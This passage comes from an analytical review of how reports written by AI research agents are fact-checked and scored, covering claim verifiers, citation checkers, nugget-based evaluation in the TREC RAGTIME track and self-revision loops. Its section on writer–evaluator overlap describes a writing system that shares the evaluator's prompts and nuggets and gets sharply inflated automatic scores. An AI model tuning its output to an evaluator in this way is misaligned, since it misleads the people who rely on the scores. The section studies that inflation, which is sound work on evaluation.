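A snippet checker splits a sentence into small facts, searches for each one and looks for a match in the extracts the search returns. This works for a date of birth, which often appears in one short sentence. But the evidence for a claim in a research report is usually spread through a document, with the method in one section and the result in another. If no extract contains the whole claim, the checker tends to return "unsupported", whether or not the claim is true.

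The scoring rule probably makes this worse. Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if the checker rejected any of its facts. If a checker wrongly rejects each true fact with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, a true sentence with four facts passes with a probability of only $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. Research reports contain many such sentences, so a checker with a tolerable error rate on single facts can reject most of a report's true sentences.

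A general research agent reads more, but it is usually used to collect and combine material on a topic. Huang and colleagues explain that such agents accept a source on the right subject without checking whether it supports the exact statement. An agent that found ten articles about booming electric bus sales might well accept the 40% figure. More searching of the same kind doesn't help. A larger search budget raised GPT-Researcher's cost from \$0.18 to \$0.28 a claim and slightly lowered its accuracy, to 68.3%.

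The numbers behind this explanation come from one agent. SmolAgents, the other general agent in the comparison, had an accuracy of 68.8%, but its published precision and recall fit that accuracy only if 41% of the claims were supported. Its precision and recall therefore can't be comparable with those in the other rows, and it is unclear whether SmolAgents also accepts too many claims.

The choice of model mattered less than the method. DeepFact-Eval scored 87.2% with GPT-5 and 72.5% with Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model. The lower score was still higher than any rival's score with GPT-4.1.

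### A verifier that helped to revise its own test

A serious objection to these comparisons is that DeepFact-Eval influenced the labels used to score it. The GPT-4.1 version supplied the evidence for the second audit, and the GPT-5 version for the third. Each time, the specialists changed labels when the verifier's arguments convinced them. Huang and colleagues then scored both versions on the revised labels. If a specialist had accepted a mistaken but persuasive argument from the verifier, that mistake would have been scored as correct.

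Many of the labels seem to have changed. At the start of the third audit, the GPT-5 version disagreed with the benchmark on 182 of the 621 claims, or 29%. On the finished benchmark, its error rate is 12.8%. Part of the drop comes from merging the "inconclusive" and "contradictory" labels, because disagreements between the two no longer count. The rest probably comes from labels that the specialists changed to match the verifier. Many of those changes were presumably right, because accuracy on the hidden claims rose in the same round.

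Under the protocol, a new agent can contest the labels before it receives a score. Huang and colleagues skipped this step for most of DeepFact-Eval's rivals, saying that none of those rivals beat it on the hidden claims.

The researchers took several precautions. The specialists did not know how good each agent was, and they were told that both the agents' verdicts and their own earlier labels contained errors. The researchers fixed the answers to the hidden claims when they wrote the claims, so no agent could influence those answers. About a month later, the specialists confirmed 99.3% of these answers and repeated 92.7% of their verdicts on the other claims. The 92.7% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the specialists could see all the agents' verdicts and reasons while relabelling.

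For later versions, Huang and colleagues plan to use mainly agents as auditors, with experts checking again once the updates exceed 5% of the labels. They also resampled the 15 reports 20,000 times to test whether a few reports had produced the result. DeepFact-Eval led GPT-Researcher by 14.7 points, with a 95% interval from 7.4 to 23.3. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of reports, but not for labels biased towards one verifier. The strongest safeguard is the set of hidden claims, and the result on those claims supports DeepFact-Eval's first place more than the exact size of its lead.

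### Results on other people's datasets

Three older datasets provide a more independent test of DeepFact-Eval because it was not used to label them. Huang and colleagues compared its verdicts with the original labels and then examined the disagreements.

| Dataset | Claims tested | Agreement with the original labels | After the audit of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 188 | 84.6% | 94.7%, estimated |
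| Factcheck-Bench (chatbot answers) | 200 | 82.0% | 93.0%, estimated |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 200 | 55.0% | Experts preferred the verifier's verdict in 28 of 30 cases |

Some of the original labels look wrong. For example, one claim that SciFact labels as true is that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind the label found no convincing association for common variants of the gene, but it found a rare mutation more often in patients, and the wider literature treats the gene as a risk factor. The disagreement also arises because SciFact's labels are based on what one abstract supports, while DeepFact-Eval searches the literature to check whether a claim is true.

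The estimates made after the audit are less certain than the agreement measured before it. Huang and colleagues attributed 12 of the 29 disagreements on SciFact to labels that the dataset's own evidence did not support. Experts then compared the two sides' reasons for the other 17 without knowing which side had given which. They could decide only 10 of these cases, and preferred the verifier's reasons in 4. The 94.7% estimate counts the verifier as correct on all 12 doubtful labels and assumes that it would also be correct in 40% of the undecided cases. Of the 29 disagreements, counting only the four that the experts decided in the verifier's favour gives 86.7%.

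The paper's account of Factcheck-Bench is inconsistent. An accuracy of 93.0% would mean that the audit resolved 22 of the 36 disagreements in the verifier's favour, but the appendix attributes 32 of them to probable label errors. Huang and colleagues also judged these cases themselves instead of asking outside experts.

On ExpertQA, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with almost half of the labels. Of the 90 disputed sentences, 14 were advice or conversation that nobody could verify. Experts examined 30 of the other 76 without seeing the label or DeepFact-Eval's verdict, and they overwhelmingly agreed with DeepFact-Eval. This is good evidence that the dataset has many bad labels, although it provides no written reasons that would settle the disputes.

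All three audits covered only the claims on which the label and the verifier disagreed. Claims that both got wrong still count as successes for the verifier, so this kind of audit can raise its score but not lower it.

### The price of a checked report

DeepFact-Eval would cost \$1.16 a claim, or \$232 for a report with 200 claims. It processes about half a million tokens per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten, with shared searches, lowers the cost to \$0.21 a claim, or \$42 a report. These estimates use token prices from December 2025.

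Grouping lowers the verifier's accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%, a loss that Huang and colleagues describe as minor. Nearly all of it comes from unsupported claims, which the verifier is supposed to catch. By the calculation above, the share it catches falls from about 77% to 56%, while it passes supported claims as often as before.

Suppose that 54 of the 200 claims are unsupported. That is 27%, the rate Huang and colleagues found after excluding the planted errors, in a sample that favoured important and suspicious claims.

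| | One claim at a time | Groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | \$232 | \$42 |
| Unsupported claims caught | 41 | 30 |
| Unsupported claims missed | 13 | 24 |
| Supported claims wrongly flagged | 17 | 16 |

The more expensive check finds 11 more bad claims for an additional \$190, or about \$17 each. That is a reasonable price for a report on which a company will base an investment, but too high for a first draft. A builder can also check only the 40 most important claims one at a time, which costs about \$46, nearly the same as checking all 200 in groups of ten.

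Human experts cost more. They spent over 400 hours on the benchmark's 944 claims, or about 25 minutes a claim across all rounds. At their average pay of \$30 an hour, this comes to nearly \$13 a claim. The first round, which used no agents, took 65.5% of the experts' time on the test set. The three audits took the other 34.5%, because fewer labels were in dispute each time.

In a simulation that audited a random three quarters of the disputes in each round, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 89.5%, only 1.4 points below the accuracy from auditing every dispute. With a quarter of the disputes audited, it reached 76.2%.

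### Checking claims against the report's own sources

An evaluator that reads only the pages a report cites costs far less to run, because it doesn't search. These citation checkers usually skip sentences without a citation, although writers often cite a source once and then rely on it for several sentences. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a claim-checking module that tries to recover the missing citations.

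Their module extracts the claims and sorts them into those with a citation, those whose source appears elsewhere in the report, and those that it can't check, such as remarks about the report's structure. For each sentence $s_i$, a language model identifies the set $R(s_i)$ of earlier sentences on which it depends. The sources to check are then

$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k)$$

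where $C(s)$ is the set of sources cited in sentence $s$. In Han and colleagues' example, a report cites a source for the record efficiency of a type of solar cell. The next sentence explains the efficiency by the cell's layers and has no citation, so the module checks it against the same source. A wrong link does limited damage, because the module still requires the page to support the claim. It could, however, lead to a false alarm if the real source was a different one.

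The example ends with a claim that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. No earlier sentence provides a source, so the module does not check the claim against any page. A separate measure of how well a report backs up its claims is meant to reflect such gaps. Still, the module cannot determine whether an unsourced claim is true, whereas an independent search could.

The module saves money in two ways. It checks all the claims that rely on the same page together, and it can retrieve only the relevant passages instead of giving the model the whole page. Han and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-5-mini against verdicts from human experts:

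| Claims checked together | Text given to the model | F1 | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole page | 87.25 | \$12.84 |
| 10 | Whole page | 90.91 | \$3.65 |
| 10 | Relevant passages | 83.10 | \$0.95 |
| 20 | Whole page | 91.61 | \$3.46 |
| 20 | Relevant passages | 87.25 | \$0.95 |

They chose groups of 20 claims with relevant passages. Checking 200 claims this way costs about \$0.19, compared with \$42 for the cheapest version of DeepFact-Eval. A full evaluation, which also grades the report on 101 quality criteria, costs between \$0.50 and \$1.00.

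Grouping claims did not hurt Han and colleagues' module here, but it made DeepFact-Eval miss many more errors, probably because DeepFact-Eval groups claims on related subjects and makes them share one set of searches, which leaves less evidence for each. Han and colleagues' module groups claims that need the same page, so each claim is still checked against the same evidence as it would be alone. Retrieving passages also removes evidence, and it lowered F1 by 4 to 8 points.

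The F1 scores describe only the last stage. With Han and colleagues' settings, the first stage found about 91% of the claims that human annotators identified, and its F1 for separating claims it should check from the rest was 79.0. Some claims are therefore never compared with a page. For those that are, a good result means that the cited source supports the claim, but the source may itself be wrong.

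### Whether a planted error lowers the score

Many systems ask the evaluator for a score instead of checking claims. *Time to REFLECT* uses paired reports to test whether such scores respond to an error. The benchmark also includes pairs of research agents' logs. A language model plants each error with one small change, and two annotators confirm that the change introduces the intended error and no other major one.

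| Location of the planted error | Pairs | Best evaluator | Clean version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the log | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Use of tools in the log | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

The published accuracies count ties as failures and do not separate them from wrong preferences. An evaluator that always gave both versions the same score would get 0%, while one that chose at random and never tied would get about 50%. Qwen3-32B scored 0.0% on reasoning errors. Nearly all of its 140 results must be ties, because 140 wrong preferences in a row would be very unlikely. If GPT-5.3-Codex had tied on 30% of the report pairs, it would have been right on 68% of the rest.

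How to interpret these results depends on what the evaluators could see. When they judged logs, their prompts contained the question and the agent's log, which by the paper's definition includes tool responses. For final reports, the paper doesn't describe any search or any step that fetches the cited pages. Some of the planted errors are hard to detect without the sources. In one report, the change swaps two citation numbers, and in another it replaces selenate with selenite, a different selenium compound, in a statement about fertiliser. An evaluator without the sources could catch the second error only if it already knew the chemistry.

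According to the paper's abstract, the evaluators were especially poor at verifying evidence, and the results for the logs support this. When the agent invented or ignored evidence in its reasoning, the best evaluator preferred the clean log in 38.0% of pairs, compared with 57.5% when the agent's reflection was shallow. When the agent attributed a claim to a source that doesn't contain it, or stated something that no source contains, the best result was 51.9%. Missing evidence is unlikely to fully explain these results, since the log includes the tools' responses.

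The pattern does not hold for final reports, where the best result on invented facts, bad citations and missing evidence was 51.8%, higher than the 43.1% for incomplete or off-topic content and the 50.0% for poor expression. Some faults of expression are also tiny, such as "admit" in place of "admits", and a sensible evaluator might give a long report the same score with or without them. The study did not test the same evaluators with and without the sources, so it can't show how many missed errors came from a lack of evidence.

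When Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only the passage containing the error instead of the whole report, its accuracy on the report pairs rose from 32.5% to 56.9%, the highest figure in this comparison. A builder doesn't know in advance which passage that is and would have to score all of them. The evaluators did worse when they had to pick the clean version from a set with four to seven faulty ones, particularly with logs.

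### Guidance from experts for scoring whole reports

Han and colleagues tried to improve an evaluator's scores for whole reports by telling it what a good report on the topic must contain. For each of 50 tasks, an expert wrote a list of required points that the evaluator could look for in the report, and another expert in the field reviewed the list. These lists are the same kind of outside evidence as lists of nuggets.

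Five language models scored 45 reports, with one addition to the instructions at a time. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far the five agreed with one another and is interpreted like Cohen's kappa.

| Instructions to the evaluators | Agreement among the five (alpha) | Average correlation with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Give an overall score | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Score several dimensions | 0.32 | 0.66 |
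| Add 101 detailed criteria | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Add expert guidance | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The evaluators disagreed more when given detailed criteria alone than when simply asked for an overall score, perhaps because each model had to apply its own interpretation of "complete" or "well reasoned" to an unfamiliar subject. The guidance gave them all the same facts to look for.

The models' correlation with human experts also rose and was close to the 0.81 between the experts themselves, which matters because higher agreement between models alone would not show that their scores had improved. But the guidance, like nuggets, doesn't help with wrong claims that its author did not foresee.

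## How grounded evaluators compare with human assessors

Nugget checks and citation checks catch different faults. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combines them in a framework called ARGUE. Both people and language models can apply it, so their verdicts can be compared.

ARGUE compares systems that write reports on the same requests from the same fixed collection of documents. Each system's score is the average over its reports, so studies of ARGUE mostly test whether an evaluator ranks systems as people do. Ranking systems is easier than judging a single report correctly, because errors on individual reports can cancel out in the average.

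### The judgments and the scores

A nugget in ARGUE is a question with one or more acceptable answers, each linked to documents in the collection that contain it. Mayfield and colleagues call nuggets opinions, not facts, because the assessor decides which questions matter. The system that writes the report must not see the nuggets. The framework also assumes that the documents are truthful.

The evaluator then answers a series of yes-or-no questions about each sentence:

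- If the sentence has citations, does each cited document support it? A citation counts only for the sentence that carries it.
- If it has none, does it need one? Introductions, background from the request and summaries of cited sentences do not. According to *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), which adapts ARGUE to video, neither do repetitions of earlier statements.
- Does the sentence answer a nugget question, and is the answer correct? A report can also earn credit by correctly stating that the collection does not answer the question.

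Walden, Mason and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-ARGUE*, automated the framework. Their program puts most of these questions to a language model and looks up the rest, such as whether a cited document is linked to a nugget. It calculates

$$P = \frac{\text{sentences that all their cited documents support}}{\text{sentences scored}}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_j w_j a_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $P$ is sentence precision and $R$ is nugget recall. The value $a_j$ is 1 if the report answers nugget $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise. In the plain version, every weight $w_j$ is 1. The weighted version gives vital nuggets a weight of 1 and merely useful ones 0.5. The overall score is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.

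Suppose an evaluator checks a ten-sentence report on electric buses against five nuggets. Sales growth in 2025, the number of charging stations and the last diesel purchase are vital, while battery prices and subsidies are useful.

| | Content of the sentence | Citation check | Nugget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | None needed | None |
| 2 | Sales rose 40% in 2025 | Fails: the source covers half a year | Wrong answer |
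| 3 | Number of charging stations | Passes | Correct |
| 4 | Year of the last diesel purchase | Passes | Correct |
| 5 | Battery prices | Fails: only one of two sources supports it | Correct, but no credit |
| 6 | Name of the largest bus maker | Passes | None |
| 7 | Repair costs | Fails: no citation | None |
| 8 | More on the last diesel purchase | Passes | Already counted |
| 9 | A trial in cold weather | Passes | None |
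| 10 | Summary | None needed | None |

Mayfield and colleagues suggest ignoring sentences that need no citation when scoring a report, which leaves eight here. Five of them pass, so precision is $P = 5/8 = 0.625$. The report covers two of the five nuggets, so recall is $R = 2/5 = 0.40$, or $2/4 = 0.50$ with weights. The unweighted $F_1$ is 0.49. Sentence 5 earns no credit because this example follows a stricter rule from a recent evaluation campaign, which counts a nugget only if the citations support the sentence that answers it.

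With a press release that wrongly gave 40% for the whole year, $P$ would rise to 0.75. Recall might rise too, because the acceptable answers come from the collection, and an assessor who found both 22% and 40% there could accept either.

A citation can also support its sentence but add nothing the reader asked for. The *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) reports that in an earlier trial of the framework, the best systems scored close to 0.9 on the main ARGUE measure, but the best score for the share of citations that led to a relevant document was only about 0.3.

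### How the RAGTIME assessors worked

The largest comparison so far comes from TREC, a series of evaluation campaigns by the US standards agency NIST. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) covers 61 report-writing runs, each consisting of one system's full set of reports. The systems drew on about four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, although 14 runs used only the English ones.

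The assessors first read documents that the submitted reports had cited or that participants' search systems had ranked highly, and noted useful facts in English. Without help from a language model, they turned these facts into questions called nuggets, averaging 16 per request. Next they judged whether each cited document supported the sentence that cited it, and counted partial support as no support. Finally they compared 24,399 report sentences with the nuggets.

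These nuggets depend on the participants as a group rather than on any single writer. If no system found a document containing the official bus statistics, the annual figure was unlikely to become a nugget.

In RAGTIME, people assessed only short reports of up to 2,000 characters (roughly 300 words). Lawrie and colleagues considered human assessment of the 10,000-character reports too expensive, so only Auto-ARGUE scored those. RAGTIME therefore has no human assessments of reports as long as those a deep research agent usually writes.

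### How closely the rankings agreed

For the short reports, Lawrie and colleagues compared the assessors' ranking of the runs with Auto-ARGUE's, using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs of runs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

| | Sentence support | Nugget coverage | F1 |
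|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau between the two rankings | 0.663 | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Pairs in the same order (approximate) | 83% | 77% | 81% |
| Correlation of scores on single topics | 0.440 | 0.604 | 0.607 |

This track calls sentence precision "sentence support" and nugget recall "nugget coverage". Auto-ARGUE used the human-written nuggets, so this comparison tests how well a model applies them, not whether it could have chosen them. Agreement was even lower on a variant of tau that gives less weight to swaps between runs with similar scores, so near-ties are probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

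The two sets of scores also differ greatly in level. For a run the organisers submitted, the assessors judged 55% of sentences supported and 23% of nuggets covered, while Auto-ARGUE's figures were 77% and 50%. (The published human F1 scores look about half as high as these components imply, but a constant factor would not change the ranking.) If the threshold were 75% of sentences supported, the run would pass on Auto-ARGUE's scores and fail on the assessors'.

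### The missing human judgments

Some of the judgments behind the "human" scores came from a model. An error in distributing the work left 7,961 of the 25,032 citation judgments undone, and Lawrie and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini fill them in. Elsewhere they call such gaps rare, but this one covers 32% of the total. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had judged, the model's precision and recall were both about 0.81. If its error rate was similar on the missing pairs, about 1,500 of its labels differ from what an assessor would have chosen.

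The organisers recalculated the scores twice to find out how much this matters, first treating every missing citation as good and then treating every one as bad. The table shows how the resulting rankings correlate with the ranking that uses the model's labels.

| Assumption about the missing judgments | Sentence support | Nugget coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citations support their sentences | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
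| No citation supports its sentence | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model's labels thus had almost the same effect as rejecting every missing citation. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 Mini was very strict. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the validation sample, where precision and recall were nearly equal, which normally means that the model accepted about as many pairs as people did. The missing pairs may have differed from those in the sample.

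For almost a third of the citations, the "human" judgments compared with Auto-ARGUE's came from another language model, GPT-5 Mini. Errors that GPT-5 Mini shares with Auto-ARGUE's Llama model would make the correlation too high, while errors of its own would make it too low. The ranking by sentence support is the least certain because it changes a great deal if the missing citations were mostly good.

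### A simple citation check in first place

Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, students at the University of New Hampshire, used the same track data to compare several kinds of evaluator. *UNH @ Rag4Reports* describes their entries in a 2026 competition in which each evaluator ranked the RAGTIME systems. Their best entry came first among the submissions, with a tau of 0.56 against the human ranking, while the organisers' own Auto-ARGUE scored 0.64.

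The winning method uses a small classifier trained to recognise when one text implies another, not a large language model. It pairs each passage that has a citation with the first document cited, then calculates the share of pairs in which the document implies the passage. It ignores uncited sentences and any further citations, and it doesn't check whether the report answers the request. A language model that applied a five-item checklist to the report without access to its sources reached only 0.30, and ranking reports by length reached 0.22.

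Tran and colleagues conclude that citation faithfulness is the most essential signal, but their discussion suggests a narrower reading, because the official ranking put great emphasis on citations. On their development data, the citation check had a tau of 0.53 with a ranking by citation support but only 0.25 with a ranking by nuggets, while the checklist had taus of −0.05 and 0.67, respectively. Each method mainly measured what it was built to measure, so another method could have agreed best with an official ranking that gave more weight to coverage.

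Different students also chose different models and prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the value of checking citations. The published results for one method, which looks for the best supporting document for each claim, are inconsistent, with 0.555 in one table and 0.291 in another. The citation check ranked whole systems fairly well, but its correlation on single topics was only 0.17, compared with 0.61 for Auto-ARGUE, so it is unreliable for choosing the better of two drafts on the same topic.

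### Nuggets from memory and nuggets from documents

Another New Hampshire entry had a language model write nugget questions from only the request and its background knowledge of the topic. The model then graded whether the documents the writing system had retrieved answered each question fully, partly or not at all. This entry reached a tau of 0.47, and Tran and colleagues recommend the approach for checking content.

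Such a nugget is only partly external. The model writes a question without an answer, so it can't mark a report down for contradicting a false memory. Whether the documents contain an answer depends only on the documents. But the model alone decides which questions matter, and a question can include an assumption from the model's memory. One of the examples, "Why did Geoffrey Hinton leave Google in 2023?", assumes that he left that year.

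A model that has no information about bus sales in 2025 may never generate a question about them, so a report that omits the year's most important figure would lose no points. The grades also measure the documents retrieved by the writer's own searches, not the finished text, so a writer that found the right page but misreported it would still score well.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, instead start from documents retrieved by a separate search system. A language model summarises each document, then writes up to six answers with matching questions. The program merges questions that mean the same, removes implausible answers and selects the 20 best nuggets per topic. To select them, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on 19 quality criteria, with human-written nuggets as the positive examples.

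When Auto-ARGUE scored the RAGTIME runs with these nuggets and with the assessors' nuggets, the two rankings had a tau of 0.734. A harder test is agreement with people who both wrote and applied the nuggets:

| Nuggets that Auto-ARGUE applied | NeuCLIR 2024 | RAGTIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.630 | 0.578 |
| DoGMaTiQ, full method | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| DoGMaTiQ, random selection | 0.552 | 0.372 |

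Replacing the human-written nuggets lowered agreement by 0.04 to 0.07. Most of the shortfall from perfect agreement was already present when a model applied the human-written nuggets. Small differences in these figures deserve little weight, though. Walden and colleagues originally obtained 0.73 for the human-written nuggets on NeuCLIR, and Li and colleagues attribute their lower figure to randomness in the language model and a stricter version of Auto-ARGUE.

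Rankings also agree despite large differences between the nuggets themselves. For a report on the Murchison meteorite, Li and colleagues matched ten human-written nuggets with the closest generated ones, and only two pairs clearly covered the same information. For instance, the assessor wanted to know how heavy the meteorite was, while the closest generated question was how many dust particles scientists had extracted from it. Such differences partly average out over many topics, but they can greatly raise or lower a single report's score.

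Nuggets taken from documents are more external than nuggets taken from the model's memory, because each answer comes from a text the model did not write. But the model still influences them when it removes answers that seem implausible beside the others. If five trade websites give 40% for bus sales and only the statistics office gives 22%, the model could delete the correct answer.

### Checking only the claims that could change a preference

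To limit verification, the evaluator in *CompareDR* checks only claims that could change its judgment. It scores each report on some criteria and compares two reports directly on others. When a score depends on an uncertain fact, the evaluator sends the passage to a second model, which reads the cited pages, searches further if necessary, and returns its findings for use on that criterion.

The researchers tested the evaluator on 80 pairs of research reports, drawn from 40 tasks in Chinese and English. A member of the project team read each pair without knowing which systems had written it and chose the better report or a tie. The evaluator matched 69 of the 80 choices, or 86.25%. GPT-5.5, asked only to compare the full reports, matched 67. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.75 to 8.75 percentage points, so the more elaborate evaluator may have no advantage.

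The researchers then removed parts of the evaluator one at a time:

| Version | Human preferences matched | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluator | 86.25% | – |
| Only scores for single reports | 77.50% | −8.75 |
| Only direct comparisons | 82.50% | −3.75 |
| No feedback from verification | 86.25% | 0.00 |
| Summaries instead of detailed maps of the arguments | 83.75% | −2.50 |

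Verification did not improve overall agreement, although it used about 108 million of the 688 million tokens recorded in the main evaluation of nine systems. It did change individual scores. In a report on removing alcohol from wine, verification showed that a description of one technique cited a study of a different one, which lowered the evidence score from 4 to 3 out of 5. In another report, it revealed that a study dated only "2024" had appeared in September, after the task's May cutoff.

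The checks also introduced errors. In some cases the evaluator lowered a score because it could not open a source, contrary to its instructions.

The zero may mean that verification found too little of importance to change which report was better, or that the human preferences cannot reflect what it found. The reviewer received the question, the definitions of the criteria and the two reports, but the paper describes no step in which the reviewer checked the sources. If a reviewer prefers a well-organised report that contains the 40% figure to a duller one with the correct 22%, an evaluator that checks the figure and switches to the duller report is marked wrong, while one that ignores the figure is marked right.

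Agreement with human preferences, however high, can't establish factual accuracy, because even specialists accepted many planted errors in their own fields when they worked without an agent's evidence. The evaluator agreed with the reviewer least often on which report had better evidence, at 58.75%. There was only one reviewer, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed.

*CompareDR* separately tested the evaluator on reports that the researchers had deliberately improved, worsened or rewritten at equal quality. It recognised 80% of the improvements but only 47.5% of the deteriorations. This test doesn't fill the gap either, because the revisions were meant to change the analysis and presentation but keep the factual material.

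### When the writer and the evaluator share material

An evaluator that ranks today's systems as people do may not do so for later systems if developers build them around its criteria, prompts or nuggets, a problem called circularity.

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, tested how far a report-writing system's knowledge of the evaluation can distort Auto-ARGUE's scores. They gave their own system, Crucible, different amounts of this knowledge. Scores generally rose as Crucible had more in common with the evaluator, and they reached 0.97 to 0.99 on the main measures when the two used the same prompts and nuggets. People had written those nuggets without help from a model, so human authorship alone gave no protection once Crucible knew them.

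Dietz and colleagues do not believe that the near-perfect scores reflect real achievements. Their direct evidence is slight, since they compared only two reports on one topic and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. One of them found the citations in the modified report more faithful, so sharing material with the evaluator can bring some real improvement along with the inflated score.

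The RAGTIME results provide stronger evidence. Nine runs labelled as Crucible have both human and automatic scores. Auto-ARGUE found support for an average of 93% of their sentences, 16 percentage points more than for the organisers' own run. In the human scores, the lead was less than one point (56% against 55%). The automatic scores therefore greatly exaggerated Crucible's lead, although the exact gap is uncertain because GPT-5 Mini filled in some of the judgments. Crucible also did well by human standards, and one of its runs had the highest human score for sentence support in the track.

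Using the same model to write and evaluate reports may be enough to cause a similar problem. When Li and colleagues generated nuggets with Llama instead of Claude, agreement with the ranking from human-written nuggets fell from 0.734 to 0.319. They noticed that ten Crucible runs, which also used Llama, received inflated scores, and they recommend using different models for writing and evaluating. Their data do not establish that the shared model caused the inflation. The Llama and Claude nuggets agreed equally well with the fully human ranking, at 0.505, although the Llama nuggets were worse at ordering the top systems. Li and colleagues also did not run Crucible with Claude, which would have shown whether the inflation depends on sharing a model.

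This can happen without any intention to cheat, as when two teams use the same popular model or a developer adopts a published prompt because it works well. Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, in which developers submit their systems without access to the prompts and nuggets used to score them. The same precaution makes sense inside a company. If one evaluator has guided the development of a report-writing system, a second evaluator with different nuggets, and preferably a different model, should check whether the reports have improved.

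## What happens when a writer acts on the evaluator's reports

An evaluator can rank reports much as people do and still give advice that makes a report worse. Researchers first studied this problem with short answers, by having a model review and revise its own work.

### Self-correction with and without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, prompted models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer and then answer again, without any information from outside the model. On school-level arithmetic, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often sound relevant, so asking the model to look for mistakes can push it towards one of them.

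Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang, Chen and colleagues traced some of these gains to the answer key, which the earlier experiments used to stop the revision once the model's answer was correct. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. The key kept the model from changing correct answers and gave it another try at the wrong ones, but did not show it how to solve them.

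Another reported gain from revision came from a weak first prompt. In a writing task with fixed requirements, the feedback described the requirements more fully than the original instructions did. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) added a search engine to the review. ChatGPT first answered a question from memory. It then searched the web, read up to 400 characters from the top page, criticised its answer and revised it, for up to three rounds. On three sets of 500 questions, its F1 score (here a measure of overlap with the correct answer) rose by an average of 7.7 points. When the model wrote its own "evidence" instead of searching, the gain was 2.3 points. An older model, Text-Davinci-003, gained nothing without the search engine.

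Even with search, the revisions made some correct answers worse. When Gou and colleagues let ChatGPT revise only its wrong answers, the average gain was 12.4 points, so changes to correct answers apparently eliminated more than a third of the possible improvement. Outside feedback mattered less for arithmetic, where ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% when it could run its programs and to 77.0% when it could only reread them.

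These models date from 2023, and later work has narrowed the negative conclusion. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes it outright. In mathematics, Lee and Liang's models selected useful training examples from their own solutions. The newer experiments by Kumar and colleagues suggest that the value of revising depends on what the writer can consult while doing it.

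### Revision loops scored by a program

Kumar and colleagues, who compared source-blind and source-informed evaluators, also sent the evaluators' reports back to the writer. In their main test, two small open models wrote 1,080 responses to instructions with 1,664 checkable constraints on features such as length, format and keywords. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed each response, the model that wrote it revised it, and a program counted how many constraints the revision met. Using a program avoided the risk that a second evaluator would share the first one's errors and count them as improvements.

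Before revision, the responses met 84% of the constraints. A bare request to revise raised that share by 2.5 percentage points. The writer still had the original instruction, and by rereading it fixed 98 failed constraints but broke 56 that it had already met.

Feedback from the source-blind evaluator, which saw only the response, lowered the pass rate by 14.5 points. The writer fixed about as many constraints as before (90) but broke 331. The evaluator had wrongly flagged 185 of those. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the writer broke while changing something else.

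When the evaluator could see the instruction, the gain was 3.8 points, only slightly more than from the bare request. With a perfect list of the failed constraints, produced by the checking program, the gain was 5.9 points. The writer broke only 13 constraints when using this list, which implies that it fixed about 111.

On a subset of 300 responses, Kumar and colleagues repeated the process for three rounds, with a new review each time. Source-blind feedback lowered the pass rate from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%. Feedback from the informed evaluator raised it by 4.8 points, then 2.5, then 0.2, to a final 92.6%. With the bare request, it ended at 89.9%. The informed evaluator's lead depended on combining three reviews per round, because with a single review the pass rate reached only 87.4%.

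An evaluator that sees neither the task nor the requirements is an extreme case. In a more realistic test, Kumar and colleagues showed the evaluator the user's request but removed the formatting and similar constraints, as if they were in a separate style guide. The pass rate still fell by 8.0 points, and two repetitions gave almost the same result.

They ran similar loops on question answering and arithmetic, and later replaced Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the evaluator. The table gives the change in percentage points after one round.

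| Feedback to the writer | Instruction following | Question answering | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request to revise | +2.5 | −3.0 | −19.3 |
| Source-blind Gemini | −14.5 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Source-informed Gemini | +3.8 | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| Source-blind Haiku | −9.2 | −7.3 | −3.7 |
| Source-informed Haiku | +7.1 | +15.7 | +5.7 |
| Perfect report | +5.9 | about +4 | +3.0 |

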